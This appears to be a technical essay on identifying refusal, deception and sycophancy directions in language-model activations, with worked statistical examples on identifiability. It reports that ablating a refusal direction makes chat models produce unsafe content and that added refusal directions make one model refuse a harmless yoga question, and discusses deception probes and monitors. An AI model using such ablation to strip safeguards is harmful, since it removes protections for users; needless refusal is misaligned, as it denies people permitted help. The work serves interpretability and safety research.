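# Recovering refusal and other safety behaviours as low-dimensional subspaces of language model activations: identifiability and estimation error

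## Background: activations, refusal and the single-direction finding

Interpretability research studies activations, the numbers that a language model computes between its input and its output. Researchers often treat the model's internal state as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and claim that a behaviour depends on the point's position along one or a few directions in that space. The best-known example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Researchers have made similar claims about deception, sycophancy and other behaviours that matter for safety.

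### Activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector: each adds its output to it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

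$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, an idea that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its value at one layer and one token position is a vector called an activation.

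All layers add to the same vector, so an early layer can pass a signal to a later one by adding to that vector along a direction the later layer responds to. *Talking Heads* (2024) documents such channels in two language models, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. It is therefore plausible that a behaviour could depend on a low-dimensional subspace of the activations.

### Refusal and the contrast set

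Chat models learn to refuse during the training that follows their initial training on text. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes refusal as the ability to comply with harmless requests while refusing harmful, unethical or policy-violating ones. An ordinary chat model must determine early whether to refuse, because the first words of its reply are usually already an apology or an agreement. Chat software wraps each request in a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Researchers usually look for refusal in the activations at these post-instruction positions, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced a word.

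What researchers look with is a contrast set: two groups of prompts, for example harmful and harmless, whose activations they record at the same layer and position. The simplest comparison is the difference of means,

$$r = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} x_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} x_j^{-},$$

where the $x^+$ are activations on the $n_+$ harmful prompts and the $x^-$ those on the $n_-$ harmless ones. With more and more prompts $r$ settles on a fixed vector, which gives the mean-shift direction. Whatever the two groups have in common on average cancels in the subtraction. Whatever differs between them stays in, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and tone as well as in whether the model refuses them.

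*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same formula for both safety refusal and abstention, where a model declines because the question has no answer.

### Directions, subspaces and angles

A direction is a vector whose length does not matter, so we scale it to length one and write it $\hat{r}$. A subspace of dimension $k$ consists of all weighted sums of $k$ independent directions; for $k=1$ it is a line through the origin. An orthonormal basis of the subspace is a set of $k$ vectors in it, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. If these vectors are the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $U$, the projection of an activation $x$ onto the subspace is $UU^{\top}x$, the point of the subspace closest to $x$. For a single direction, the projection is $(\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}$. The cosine between two vectors is their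 inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For example, with $d=3$, suppose an activation is $x=(2,1,2)$ and a difference of means is $r=(3,4,0)$. The length of $r$ is 5, so $\hat{r}=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. The inner product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is 2, so the projection of $x$ onto the line spanned by $\hat{r}$ is $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0)$. Since $x$ has length 3, the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $\hat{r}$ is $2/3$, and the angle is about 48 degrees.

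Three dimensions are a poor guide to what counts as a large cosine in a real model. Two directions drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 for $d=4096$, a common size. A cosine of 0.3 between two estimated directions is therefore well above chance on this baseline, even though the angle is still more than 70 degrees. (Real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions, so the fair baseline is usually higher.)

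Comparing the orientations of two subspaces of more than one dimension takes more than one angle. Zhu and Knyazev (2012), in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*, give the standard definition of these principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In practice, the angles are computed from matrices $U$ and $V$ whose columns are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^{\top}V$, the factors by which this matrix stretches vectors along its main axes.

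To continue the example, let one plane contain the first two coordinate axes, and let another have the basis $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(-0.64,\,0.48,\,0.6)$. Then

$$U^{\top}V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.64 \\ 0.8 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No pair of basis vectors has a cosine above 0.8, but the singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the principal angles are 0 and about 37 degrees. The planes share the line through $\hat{r}$, which comparing basis vectors one pair at a time would have missed. A published basis is one of infinitely many for the same subspace, and the principal angles are the same for all of them.

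### Activation addition and directional ablation

The difference of means describes a correlation between activations and the type of prompt. To find out whether the model's output depends on a direction, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Activation addition shifts them along the direction,

$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher sets. Directional ablation removes the component along it,

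$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x,$$

or, for a subspace with orthonormal basis $U$, $x' = x - UU^{\top}x$. In the example above, addition with $\alpha=1$ gives $(5,5,2)$ and raises the component along $\hat{r}$ from 2 to 7. Ablation gives $(0.8,\,-0.6,\,2)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is 0 and whose other components are those of the original. Addition measures whether more of the direction brings the behaviour out, and ablation whether the behaviour persists without it.

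### The single-direction finding

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal directions in the activations of 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose among them using 32 more of each, the validation prompts. The harmful prompts came from existing safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

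They computed a difference of means at every layer and every post-instruction position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which gives 160 candidates. To compare candidates quickly, without generating text, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal in that model (for Gemma, the "I" of "I cannot") and took the log-odds of the sum, $\log\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. A value of zero means that a refusal is as likely as not. They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered this value most on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to raise the average log-odds above zero on harmless prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 per cent of the layers. The last condition excludes directions that merely block the word "I" or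 "sorry" just before output.

The best candidate direction came from the final token position in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier position in the template in the other four. Its depth ranged from about a quarter of the way through the layers in Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters in Qwen 72B.

Arditi and colleagues then tested each model's single vector on new prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the direction was ablated at every layer and token position, the models refused less often, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, found unsafe content in their replies. They needed the classifier because counting phrases such as "I'm sorry" doesn't show whether a model actually helped. A model can apologise and then comply, or give a useless reply without apologising. They also added the vector, only at the layer it was extracted from,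 while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused because, it said, yoga can be dangerous.

The authors conclude from the two tests that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence for sufficiency is stronger in some models than in others. On the harmless validation prompts, adding the direction raised the average log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13, or roughly even odds, in Llama-3 70B. The direction is necessary only in the sense that refusal fails when it is removed from every layer; removing some other direction might also make refusal fail. The authors describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to extract the direction. They also say it is unclear what the direction means, and that it might represent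 "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Later work has partly supported the finding and partly qualified it. Wang and colleagues repeated the extraction with prompts translated into 14 languages. They found that the resulting directions were roughly parallel and that a direction from one language affected refusal in the others. English wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the directions could still reflect topic, since the translations share their topics with the originals. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four models that write out a chain of thought before answering, and grouped prompts by whether the model had refused them. Ablation worked less reliably in these models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent, so the ablated direction evidently carried more than refusal. *There Is More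 to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to a line of work that finds several dimensions where Arditi and colleagues found one.

### Directions for other safety behaviours

The concept most closely related to refusal is the model's judgement that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracts a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the last token of the chat template. When the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

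Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, also involves more than one direction. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed difference-of-means directions for agreement with false claims and for agreement with true ones. The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25, and a direction for praise stays nearly orthogonal to both throughout. For deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that linear classifiers matched to a specific type of deception can do much better than a single universal one.

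Researchers have studied persona traits in the same way. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters and averaged each model's activations for each character. They found that 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, account for 70 per cent of the variation among these averages. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows directions for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" back through a model's initial training.

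### Three questions about a claimed subspace

The subspace that encodes a behaviour may not be unique. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched for linear directions that encode deception, repeatedly projecting out the directions they had found and searching what remained. They found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. A single fit would have returned only one of these directions, with no sign that others existed. Before calling a subspace *the* refusal subspace, researchers therefore have to define what it must contain. One candidate from statistics is the central subspace, the smallest subspace that keeps all the information the activations contain about the label.

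Another sample of 128 prompts per class would have given Arditi and colleagues a somewhat different vector. Their error bars cover the refusal rates on 100 test prompts, where the standard error is at most five percentage points, so they do not measure the angle between the estimated direction and the one that unlimited data would yield. More data may not remove the uncertainty either, because different methods can converge to different directions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, estimated a deception direction from the same data by difference of means and by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. They measured how adding each direction changed the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive. On one test set, the two directions moved that judgement in opposite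 ways. The effects were small, but adding two good estimates of the same direction should at least move the judgement the same way.

A direction can be easy to read from a model's activations and still have little influence on its output. *Rift* (2026) illustrates this with a direction that ranks a lie above an honest answer 93 per cent of the time. Adding it to the activations of a small Qwen model did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight cases, though eight cases in one small model are weak evidence. Whether a direction appears to have an influence can also depend on which output a researcher measures. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on new deception scenarios, adding the difference of means shifted the model's judgement of a transcript but made its subsequent replies hardly more deceptive.

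## Deciding which subspace is to be recovered

Researchers use the name "refusal direction" for vectors that they compute in different ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* takes a difference of means between prompts sorted by content. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on models that wrongly refuse emotionally worded requests, uses the normalised weights of a linear classifier. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, also takes a difference of means, but groups the requests by whether the model refused them. Directions can also be computed without grouping prompts, as in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which obtains them from derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its activations.

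Most of these differences come from the choice among three targets: the mean-shift direction, the central subspace of the prompt label, and the read-out subspace of the model's own refusal. The first two depend on the researcher's choice of prompts and labels, while the third depends on what the model's later layers do with an activation.

### The mean-shift direction

Let $x$ be the activation at a fixed layer and position, and let $Y$ be the prompt label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The mean-shift direction is the direction of

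$$\delta = \mathrm{E}[x \mid Y=1] - \mathrm{E}[x \mid Y=0].$$

A scenario from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, helps to show what this vector captures. They studied true and false statements, but the algebra is the same for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $\theta$ to the activation, and that some other feature, say the formality of the prompt, adds a varying multiple $s$ of another vector $\varphi$. With noise $\varepsilon$ that averages to zero in both classes,

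$$x = m + Y\theta + s\varphi + \varepsilon, \qquad \delta = \theta + \big(\mathrm{E}[s \mid Y=1] - \mathrm{E}[s \mid Y=0]\big)\,\varphi.$$

If harmful and harmless prompts are equally formal on average, $\delta$ is exactly $\theta$, however much formality varies and whatever the angle between $\theta$ and $\varphi$. So $\delta$ describes what a harmful prompt adds to the activation on average. It does not depend on how widely activations spread around their class means, although that spread matters a good deal for telling individual harmful and harmless prompts apart.

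### The central subspace

Statisticians call the search for a few directions that keep everything relevant to a prediction sufficient dimension reduction. The field grew out of Ker-Chau Li's 1991 paper on a method called sliced inverse regression, and R. Dennis Cook gave it its main target in work that led up to a 1998 book, *Regression Graphics*. The aim is to find a $d \times k$ matrix $B$, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, such that the $k$ numbers $B^{\top}x$ predict the label as well as the whole activation does:

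$$Y \perp x \mid B^{\top}x, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad P(Y=1 \mid x) = P(Y=1 \mid B^{\top}x).$$

The left-hand statement is a conditional independence. Given $B^{\top}x$, the rest of the activation provides no further information about $Y$. The identity matrix always satisfies this condition, so the target is the smallest subspace that does. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels, 2025) defines the central subspace as the intersection of the column spaces of all matrices $B$ that satisfy the condition, provided that the intersection satisfies it too. Under mild conditions the intersection does, and the central subspace is then unique.

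The target is a subspace rather than a particular matrix, because if $B$ satisfies the condition, so does $BA$ for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $A$. *Riemannian Stochastic Optimization for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Pautrel and Portier, 2026) therefore treats the unknown as a point on the Grassmann manifold, the set of all $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. Specifying such a point takes $k(d-k)$ numbers (Cook and Forzani, 2008, *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression*). For $k=3$ and $d=4096$ that is 12,279, while $B$ has 12,288 entries. The other nine correspond to the entries of $A$, and data cannot determine them. Even when the central subspace is one-dimensional, the sign and length of its direction are undetermined, so anyone steering with it has to get both from elsewhere.

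The central mean subspace is a weaker target that preserves only the mean of the response: $\mathrm{E}[Y \mid x] = \mathrm{E}[Y \mid B^{\top}x]$. It always lies inside the central subspace. In an example from Nagler and colleagues, the mean of the response depends on $\beta^{\top}x$ and its spread on $\gamma^{\top}x$, so the central subspace is the span of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the central mean subspace is the span of $\beta$ alone.

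For a yes-or-no label, the central subspace and the central mean subspace are the same, because the mean of $Y$ given $x$ is $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, which determines the whole distribution of $Y$ given $x$. They can differ when a researcher replaces the label with a graded response, such as a rating of how harmful a request is. A direction that makes the ratings more variable without changing their average belongs to the central subspace but not to the central mean subspace. Pautrel and Portier describe the central mean subspace as the natural target of methods that use gradients.

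### The central subspace of two Gaussian classes

In one simple case the central subspace has an explicit formula. Suppose that activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that a share $\pi$ of the prompts is harmful. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12 (x-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_1) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_0).$$

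Because both classes have the same $\Sigma$, the terms in $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ cancel. With $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, what remains is

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The log-odds depend on the activation $x$ only through $w^{\top}x$, where $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so the line through $w$ satisfies the condition for sufficient dimension reduction. It is also the smallest subspace that does. If another matrix $B$ satisfies the condition, moving $x$ by a vector $u$ orthogonal to the columns of $B$ cannot change the log-odds. Then $w^{\top}u = 0$ for every such $u$, so $w$ lies in the column space of $B$. The central subspace is therefore the span of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Cook and Forzani prove the general version, which allows more than two classes and gives the central subspace as $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the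 span of all the mean shifts.

The share $\pi$ appears only in the constant $c$, so collecting more harmful prompts moves the threshold between the classes but does not change the direction. The central direction is the same as the mean-shift direction only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, for example when activations vary equally in all directions.

Neither normality nor a common covariance is likely to hold exactly in a language model. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) restates Li's 1991 theorem, which replaces normality with a weaker condition on the distribution of $x$. Under that condition, the mean shift lies in $\Sigma_x$ times the central subspace, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the activations over both classes together. With two classes, this gives only one direction of the central subspace, which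 may have others. If the classes are Gaussian with different covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, and the central subspace also contains the column space of $\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1}$. Two such classes could be easy to tell apart even if they had the same mean, so that $\delta = 0$.

### The read-out subspace

The read-out subspace involves no prompt labels. Let $f(x)$ be the model's own tendency to refuse, for example the log-odds of a refusal, when a researcher sets the activation to $x$ and lets the later layers run. The read-out subspace is the smallest subspace such that

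$$f(x+u) = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } u \text{ at right angles to the subspace.}$$

If $f(x)$ depends only on the projection of $x$ onto a subspace, and the columns of $A$ form a basis of that subspace, then $f(x) = g(A^{\top}x)$ for some function $g$ of fewer variables. Mathematicians call such an $f$ a ridge function. Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino (2016) show in *Many physical laws are ridge functions* that every gradient of $f$ lies in the column space of $A$, since $\nabla f(x) = A\,\nabla g(A^{\top}x)$.

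The subspace to be recovered can depend on the range of inputs. Constantine and colleagues computed the gradients of a fluid's velocity in a pipe with respect to the logarithms of five quantities, such as viscosity and pipe diameter. The velocity depended on one linear combination of these logarithms when the flow was smooth and on three when it was turbulent. Similarly, a model's refusal might depend on one direction for plainly worded requests and on several for a wider range of prompts.

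In a transformer, later layers also draw on activations at other token positions, so $f$ is a slightly different function for each prompt, and the read-out subspace has to cover all of them. Almost any direction probably has some tiny effect, so in practice researchers keep only the directions with a sizeable one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages derivatives over a thousand prompts to get one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. Each direction measures how a small change in the activation alters the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. The direction for "sorry" would be a crude read-out direction for refusal, but averaging can miss directions whose effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others.

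The central subspace and the read-out subspace can coincide in one case. Suppose that $Y$ records whether the model refused instead of whether the prompt was harmful, and that the probability of refusal depends only on $f(x)$. The central subspace for this label then lies inside the read-out subspace, and equals it if the activations vary enough. It therefore matters whether a study sorts its prompts by content or by the model's response.

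### A two-dimensional example

An example with two coordinates shows how far apart the targets can be. Let the activations in both classes be normal, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second and no correlation between them. Let the mean difference be $\delta = (1,2)$, and let the later layers read only the first coordinate when they determine whether the model refuses. The second coordinate could stand for lurid vocabulary, which is commoner in harmful prompts, varies widely in both classes, and has no effect on refusal in this model. Then

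$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean-shift direction is $(1,2)$, the central direction is $(1,0.5)$ and the read-out direction is $(1,0)$. The cosine between the mean-shift and central directions is $2/(\sqrt5\,\sqrt{1.25}) = 0.8$, an angle of 36.9°. The read-out direction is 26.6° from the central direction and 63.4° from the mean-shift direction. These angles contain no sampling error, so no amount of data would change them.

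The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can be used to compare the directions as detectors. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Target | Direction | AUROC for the prompt label | Change in the first coordinate per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction | (1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Central subspace | (1, 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.89 |
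| Read-out subspace | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The central direction is the best detector because it weights each coordinate by its mean difference divided by its variance. The class means differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, so the two coordinates are equally informative about the label. The read-out direction is the worst detector because it uses only one of them, as the model does.

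The last column would be different in a model whose later layers read only the second coordinate. A unit step along the mean-shift direction would change that coordinate by 0.89, and one along the central direction would change it by 0.45. The labelled activations would be the same in both models, so no analysis of them could tell the models apart. A researcher would need gradients or interventions to do so.

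The angles also depend on the coordinates. Dividing the second coordinate by its standard deviation of 2 gives both coordinates a variance of 1, and the mean-shift and central directions both become $(1,1)$. The 36.9° angle between them disappears because displacements and weights transform differently. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies displacements by the standard deviations, so $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,2)$, but divides weights by them, so $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0.5)$.

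*EmoRSS* performs this division after training its classifier on standardised activations. Without it, the reported vector would be in the standardised coordinates rather than the original ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply a similar rule when they transfer directions between language models. They use a linear map to carry a displacement from the first model to the second, and the map's transpose to carry a probe (a direction used to score activations) from the second model to the first.

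### Which target suits which purpose

Neuroscientists faced a similar choice when they fitted linear models to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) contrasts a surgeon, who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before removing tissue, with a builder of brain–computer interfaces, who needs to extract a signal accurately. The weights that best extract a signal can be large on a channel that only helps to cancel noise, so they would mislead the surgeon.

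Monitoring resembles the brain–computer interface. A monitor scores activations to flag harmful prompts, and for Gaussian classes with a common covariance no score separates them better than $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, so the central subspace is the natural target. Sadeghi and Becker compared a regularised form of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with the difference of means for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They needed regularisation because they had fewer examples than dimensions, which left the estimated $\Sigma$ without an inverse. The best regularised direction reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

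The advantage depends on $\Sigma$ being accurate for the prompts the monitor will see. Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. The case for $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is therefore weaker for a monitor of unfamiliar kinds of attack, whose prompts come from a different distribution.

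Removing the central subspace can leave information about the label in the rest of the activation. The definition guarantees only that the rest adds nothing once the central component is known. Linear erasure has to remove the mean shift, because a linear score has the same average in both classes for every choice of weights only if the class means coincide. In the example, projecting out the central direction $(1,0.5)$ leaves the class means 1.34 apart, whereas projecting out the mean shift $(1,2)$ leaves no gap. Even then, a nonlinear classifier may recover the label if the classes also differ in spread.

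A small displacement $v$ changes the model's tendency to refuse by about $\nabla f(x)^{\top}v$, so steering affects refusal only through the component of $v$ inside the read-out subspace. The rest of $v$ can still disturb the model's other behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker allowed for this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral text. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means in the main experiment. In a wider sweep over layers, for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

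That makes the difference of means a sensible first choice for steering when nothing is known about the read-out subspace. The ranking does not always hold, and it is reversed in the two-dimensional example. Sadeghi and Becker did not test refusal or compute a read-out subspace to explain their result. In one model, Gemma, they found that the difference of means had a large component that helped with neither detection nor steering.

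An explanation of the mechanism also has to identify the read-out subspace, because a model can represent far more about a request than its refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson looked for such a gap in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Reblitz-Richardson built a subspace of moral content from differences of means between moral and neutral texts, then took 42 pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts and swapped only the part of the activation inside this subspace from one request to the other. This partial swap reproduced 46% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement when the subspace had 3 dimensions, rising to 66% when it had 16. For refusal, the figure stayed between 22% and 27% over the same range. The direction along which the paired requests differed most had almost no effect on either moral judgement or refusal.

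In Llama-3.1 the fractions were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement, so the gap in OLMo-3 may not be typical. That gap is also less certain than the fractions suggest, since a 95 per cent interval for a related difference between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal as the activation's component along a difference-of-means direction, not by the words the model generated. The experiment therefore shows what influences that component, and it identifies the read-out subspace of refusal only to the extent that the model's answer depends on the component.

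## Checking whether the subspace is identifiable

A subspace is identifiable if unlimited data or interventions of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Once the researcher has decided which prompts count as harmful and which as harmless, each class has one mean activation, so the mean-shift direction is unique unless the two means coincide. The central subspace and the read-out subspace may not be unique, in which case more data of the same kind may not help.

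### Scale, sign and basis

The length and sign of a single direction always remain ambiguous. Steering has a similar ambiguity of scale, because adding $v$ with strength $\alpha$ produces the same activation as adding $2v$ with strength $\alpha/2$. A published steering strength therefore means little without the length of the vector.

When the subspace has several dimensions, the individual basis vectors are also ambiguous. For example, a researcher might find a three-dimensional refusal subspace and name its basis vectors "harm", "policy" and "tone". Any rotation of the three vectors within the subspace would fit the data equally well, so the researcher needs evidence other than the fit to justify the names.

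One remedy is to agree on a standard basis. *Efficient estimation in sufficient dimension reduction* (2013) describes a central subspace by $k(d-k)$ unconstrained numbers. A simple way to get such numbers is to choose the basis matrix whose first $k$ rows form the identity. For example, the plane spanned by $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and $(-0.64,\,0.48,\,0.6)$ has the standard basis $(1,\,0,\,-0.6)$ and $(0,\,1,\,0.45)$. The numbers $-0.6$ and $0.45$ specify the plane, and any other basis of the plane leads to the same two numbers.

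### When a central subspace exists

A subspace is sufficient if projecting activations onto it loses no information about the label. A central subspace exists only if the intersection of all sufficient subspaces is itself sufficient. *On Foundations of Regression Graphics* (Chiaromonte and Cook, 1997) gives an example where it is not. Suppose the activation has two coordinates and lies on the unit circle, so that $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, and the label is $x_1^2$ plus noise. Each axis is sufficient, because $x_1^2 = 1 - x_2^2$. But the axes meet only at the origin, and projecting onto the origin loses all information about the label, so there is no central subspace.

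On the unit sphere in three dimensions, the same response has a unique smallest sufficient subspace, the first axis. But the plane of the other two axes is also sufficient and does not contain the first axis, so the intersection of the two is again not sufficient. This case is relevant to language models because Llama and Qwen models rescale each activation to a fixed length before a layer processes it, so the rescaled activations lie on a sphere. The ambiguity does little harm, since in 4,096 dimensions the alternative to a single axis is a subspace of 4,095 dimensions. *Contour projected dimension reduction* (2009) proves that a central subspace exists on the sphere under a condition called contour asymmetry, which must exclude responses like $x_1^2$.

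Chiaromonte and Cook prove that a central subspace exists, whatever the response, if the activations have a probability density and their support is convex. The support is the region that activations can occupy, and it is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, use an argument that shows why the shape of the support matters. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the projections onto two sufficient subspaces, and let $f(x)$ be the probability of the label. Then $f(x) = f(Px) = f(P'Px)$, and so on. Alternating the two projections converges to the projection onto the intersection of the subspaces, so $f$ depends only on the projection of $x$ onto that intersection. The argument works only if every intermediate point stays inside the support, and on the circle the first projection already leaves it.

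Activations do not strictly have a density, because a model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts. Almost any direction gives each of the resulting activations a different score, so a lookup table could recover the label from that score alone. Assuming a density rules out such tables, and is a reasonable idealisation as long as the label varies smoothly with the activation.

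Convexity is more doubtful, because harmful and harmless prompts may form separate clusters. Suppose the harmful activations fill a disc of radius 0.5 around $(1,1)$ and the harmless ones fill an equal disc around $(-1,-1)$. Every direction within 69° of the line through their centres, including each coordinate axis, then predicts the label perfectly and so spans a sufficient subspace. These subspaces intersect only at the origin, which cannot predict the label, so no central subspace exists.

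The same example is a counterexample to a theorem of Portier and Delyon, which replaces convexity with the weaker condition that the boundary of the support has zero volume, a condition two discs meet. Their proof shows that $f$ depends only on the projection onto the intersection within any small ball, but this dependence can differ between balls, as it does between the two discs.

Nagler and colleagues regard non-existence as a minor matter in practice, since some sufficient subspace can always be found. That is right for prediction, but non-existence matters more when the goal is to identify which direction encodes harmfulness, because a choice among directions spread over 138° is not a finding about the model. Separation of this kind may also partly explain why Boxo, Yoo and colleagues found nearly 100 directions for deception in one model.

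Assuming normal distributions restores uniqueness, because the support of a normal density is the whole space. But the uniqueness then comes largely from the assumption. Suppose two normal classes have the identity matrix as their covariance and means that differ by 8 in each of two coordinates. The central direction is the diagonal, yet the first coordinate alone misclassifies only about 3 prompts in 100,000. With a contrast set of a few hundred prompts, no one could tell from predictions alone that the second coordinate matters. So when a probe separates held-out prompts almost without error, its direction depends more on the fitting method than on the data.

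Including prompts of intermediate harmfulness and rating them on a graded scale can reveal directions that a yes-or-no label misses. Chiaromonte and Cook show that cutting a graded response into two classes can shrink the central subspace but not enlarge it. For example, a single cut between harmless and mildly harmful requests may miss a direction that distinguishes mildly from severely harmful ones. Nagler and colleagues restate a theorem which implies that a finite number of suitable transformations of the response, such as cuts at different levels, is enough to recover the whole central subspace.

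Adjusting for another variable can also make the subspace non-unique. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (Soale, 2026) gives an example in which the response is $x_1 + z$ plus noise, where $z$ is a second source of data that equals $x_2$. Given $z$, the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each predict the response as well as possible. The same problem may arise when a researcher controls for a prompt's topic and the activation already encodes that topic.

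### Activations that do not fill the space

Convexity does not help if the activations lie in a flat region with fewer than $d$ dimensions. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance of the activations over both classes, and suppose that $\Sigma_x u = 0$ for some direction $u$. Then $u^{\top}x$ has zero variance, so it is the same number for every prompt, and

$$(w + cu)^{\top}x = w^{\top}x + \text{constant}$$

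for every $c$. If $w$ is a sufficient direction, so is $w + cu$.

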